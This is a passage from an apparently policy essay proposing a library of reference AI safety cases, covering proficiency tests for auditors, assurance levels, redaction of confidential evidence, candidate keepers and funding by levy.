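Shared profiles can also delay new kinds of product. The American scheme accepts products for evaluation only against profiles it has approved, so a company with an unusual product may have to wait until someone writes a profile for it. AI developers could wait too long if their models change every few months. A regulator could reduce the delay by letting developers argue a new type of case from scratch, with more reviewers than usual.

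### Examining auditors with common cases

The library's force can apply to the auditor instead of the case. Testing laboratories already work this way through proficiency testing, which is covered by the international standard ISO/IEC 17043. A provider sends many laboratories the same item, such as water containing a known amount of lead, then compares each answer with an assigned value. The standard's 2010 edition also covers "interpretive" schemes, in which the item can be a case study, and a safety case would fit that description.

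Where answers are numbers, providers often use a score that shows how far a participant is from the assigned value:

z = (participant's answer − assigned value) / standard deviation for the test

Suppose auditing firms rate from 0 to 100 how well the evidence supports a claim. The assigned value is 40 and the provider sets the standard deviation at 10, so a firm that answers 65 gets a z-score of 2.5. By convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one of 3 or more in either direction is unsatisfactory, and anything in between is a warning. For accept-or-reject verdicts, the provider would count how many flawed cases each firm accepted and how many sound cases it rejected, and would also check the firm's reasons.

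The standard allows the assigned value to come from how the provider made the item, from experts or from the participants. A planted flaw is equivalent to a known amount of lead in a test sample. AI auditing should avoid using the participants' consensus, because if 15 of 20 firms missed a planted flaw, the five that found it would be marked wrong.

Laboratories have an incentive to take special care with test samples, and auditing firms could similarly give the exam to their best auditor. To prevent this, the provider could choose at random which of a firm's auditors must take it. Disguised tests would be more realistic, and some forensic laboratories already slip mock evidence into their ordinary casework. But there are so few leading AI developers that an auditor would quickly realise if one was made up. A real developer could instead help the examiner plant a flaw in a genuine submission,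 as long as the examiner revealed the flaw before anyone relied on the audit.

California or Virginia could make passing such tests a condition of registration, using hidden cases as well as public ones. An auditor would still be free to judge each submission but would lose her registration if she repeatedly missed serious flaws. This looks like a better starting point than binding precedent because it presses auditors to judge well without requiring them to follow any single verdict. However, auditors worried about the test may start to favour whatever they think the examiners want.

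### What a verdict rests on

A verdict also depends on how much the reviewer had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation.

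Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, a time-limited audit that matches the best current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI in general. Their near-term goal for the leading companies is AAL-2, which requires more private information and relies less on the company's statements. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet. At AAL-4, the top level, auditors would monitor continuously and could rule out any significant deception by the company.

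Each reference case needs one more field, stating the assurance level behind its verdict, because auditors with different access could both reason well and reach opposite verdicts. Suppose the developer in Wren's flawed twin reported 40 failures but left out the 22 refusals. An auditor at AAL-1 might have only the summary, and could reasonably accept the result if the developer told her that its testers had removed refusals. An auditor at AAL-2 might open the logs and find that this was false. Without the extra field, a trainee may think she missed something that she had no way of seeing.

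Invented cases have the advantage that no real company has to reveal anything. An editor can write the logs as well as the summary, put the refusals on page 600, and see which readers find them. An examiner could also play the developer's head of testing and answer questions, which would test the skill that Chiodo considers most important.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when the main assumptions behind them no longer hold. A library's editors could base each expiry rule on the audit's assumptions.

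### Publishing without giving too much away

A dispute at OpenAI shows why contributors would need written rules on confidentiality. The company dismissed three safety researchers around the time it published its guidelines. According to 机器之心's *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (2026), OpenAI said they had shared confidential information with an outside safety evaluator without following set procedures. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a "breach of trust".

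The researchers disagree. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they acted within the working norms of the time, that the company had encouraged staff to draw on independent experts, and that colleagues no longer know what is allowed. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right about what the three shared. Either way, employees are unlikely to help a library if they think they could lose their jobs over an ordinary conversation with its editors.

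Different parts of a case need different treatment:

| Material | Public version | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Claims and reasoning | Publish in full | The same |
| Test results | Publish totals, refusals and numbers of attempts | Individual results and logs |
| Tasks about weapons or hacking | Describe the skill tested, or invent a harmless task with the same structure | The real tasks, for vetted reviewers |
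| Details of security and monitoring | State what the control achieves | How it works and its known weaknesses |
| Trade secrets, such as training methods | Replace with invented details | The originals, for a few reviewers on site |
| Verdict, reasons and dissents | Publish, with dangerous details removed | The full text |

The usual compromise is to redact the real document. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the public could get a summarised or redacted report while boards, executives and sometimes regulators get the full one. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that she expects redaction to become a political and commercial question. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has ruled out removing a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But a company could still remove the evidence behind the finding for a legitimate reason, and the public would have to take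 the finding on trust.

Redaction matters more for a library than for an ordinary audit. When Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most informative, readers could still learn METR's conclusion, but they couldn't practise reaching it. An editor could rewrite such a case with invented figures that support the same verdict, then ask reviewers who saw the original to confirm that nothing essential had changed. The library should label the rewritten case as invented so that nobody cites it as evidence about a real model.

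The Common Criteria scheme similarly lets a company publish a shortened security target with proprietary details removed, while the laboratory's full technical report stays confidential. Readers of the short version can still see what the laboratory evaluated and under what assumptions.

For dangerous subjects, editors should start from a harmless example instead of removing details from a real one. A case about a biological weapon could become one about repairing a rare machine, where someone might likewise pass a written test but be unable to do the work. Trainees could learn to notice that gap without reading anything useful to a terrorist. They wouldn't learn whether a particular biology test resembles laboratory work, so auditors of biological risk would also need restricted cases and a biologist's help. Before each public case is released, someone who knows the subject should check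 it on its own and together with the earlier ones, because harmless details can become dangerous in combination.

### Possible keepers

None of the obvious candidates could do the whole job well:

| Keeper | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can demand real cases and give verdicts legal force | Has to defend its own past decisions |
| Safety institute | Tests leading models itself | May depend on developers for access |
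| Standards body | Has procedures for reaching international agreement | Slow |
| Industry body | Its members hold the real cases | Would judge its own members' arguments |
| Auditors' association | Knows where auditors disagree | Its members earn their fees from developers |

The FDA's experience with infusion pumps suggests that a regulator may collect hundreds of useful arguments and publish none of them. A standards body would be better at agreeing on the format of an entry than on its contents, because leading AI models change within months and standards bodies can be slow. SAE's committee took 19 years to revise its aviation guidelines. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so an industry library could start quickly. It would be a good source of cases, but few outsiders would trust its verdicts on its own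 members.

Accountants offer one model for an auditors' association. Desai describes a joint service from their American professional body and a firm called AIUC. The service combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Auditors would know better than anyone which arguments cause trouble in practice, but their association might prefer an exam that most of its members could pass.

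A safety institute seems the best keeper of the cases and verdicts. Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes templates and tests leading models. The obvious candidate in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has a section in a draft federal bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments. The institute should let outsiders appeal against a verdict to people who took no part in reaching it. A separate provider could run the examinations, and regulators could decide what force the results have.

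The library would probably cost little compared with the audits. Suppose it has 60 cases, each case takes 20 days to write, and seven reviewers each spend three days on it. That comes to 2,460 days of work. At an invented rate of $1,500 a day, the total would be about $3.7 million, or about $615,000 for each of the six companies that signed the accord. Secure rooms, renewals and restricted cases would add to this.

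How the money reaches the library matters more than the amount. Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books, as proof that auditors have a reputation to protect. But the threat of ruin didn't stop Andersen from approving a paying client's false accounts. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, observe cooling-off periods before moving to or from a company they audit, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly reviewer. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients.

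A compulsory levy based on developers' revenue could fund the library. A public body would collect the levy and pay it out several years ahead, so that no developer could cut its contribution after a bad verdict. Auditors could pay for their own examinations. The public cases should be free to read, since a small developer may not be able to afford advisers to tell it what reviewers expect.
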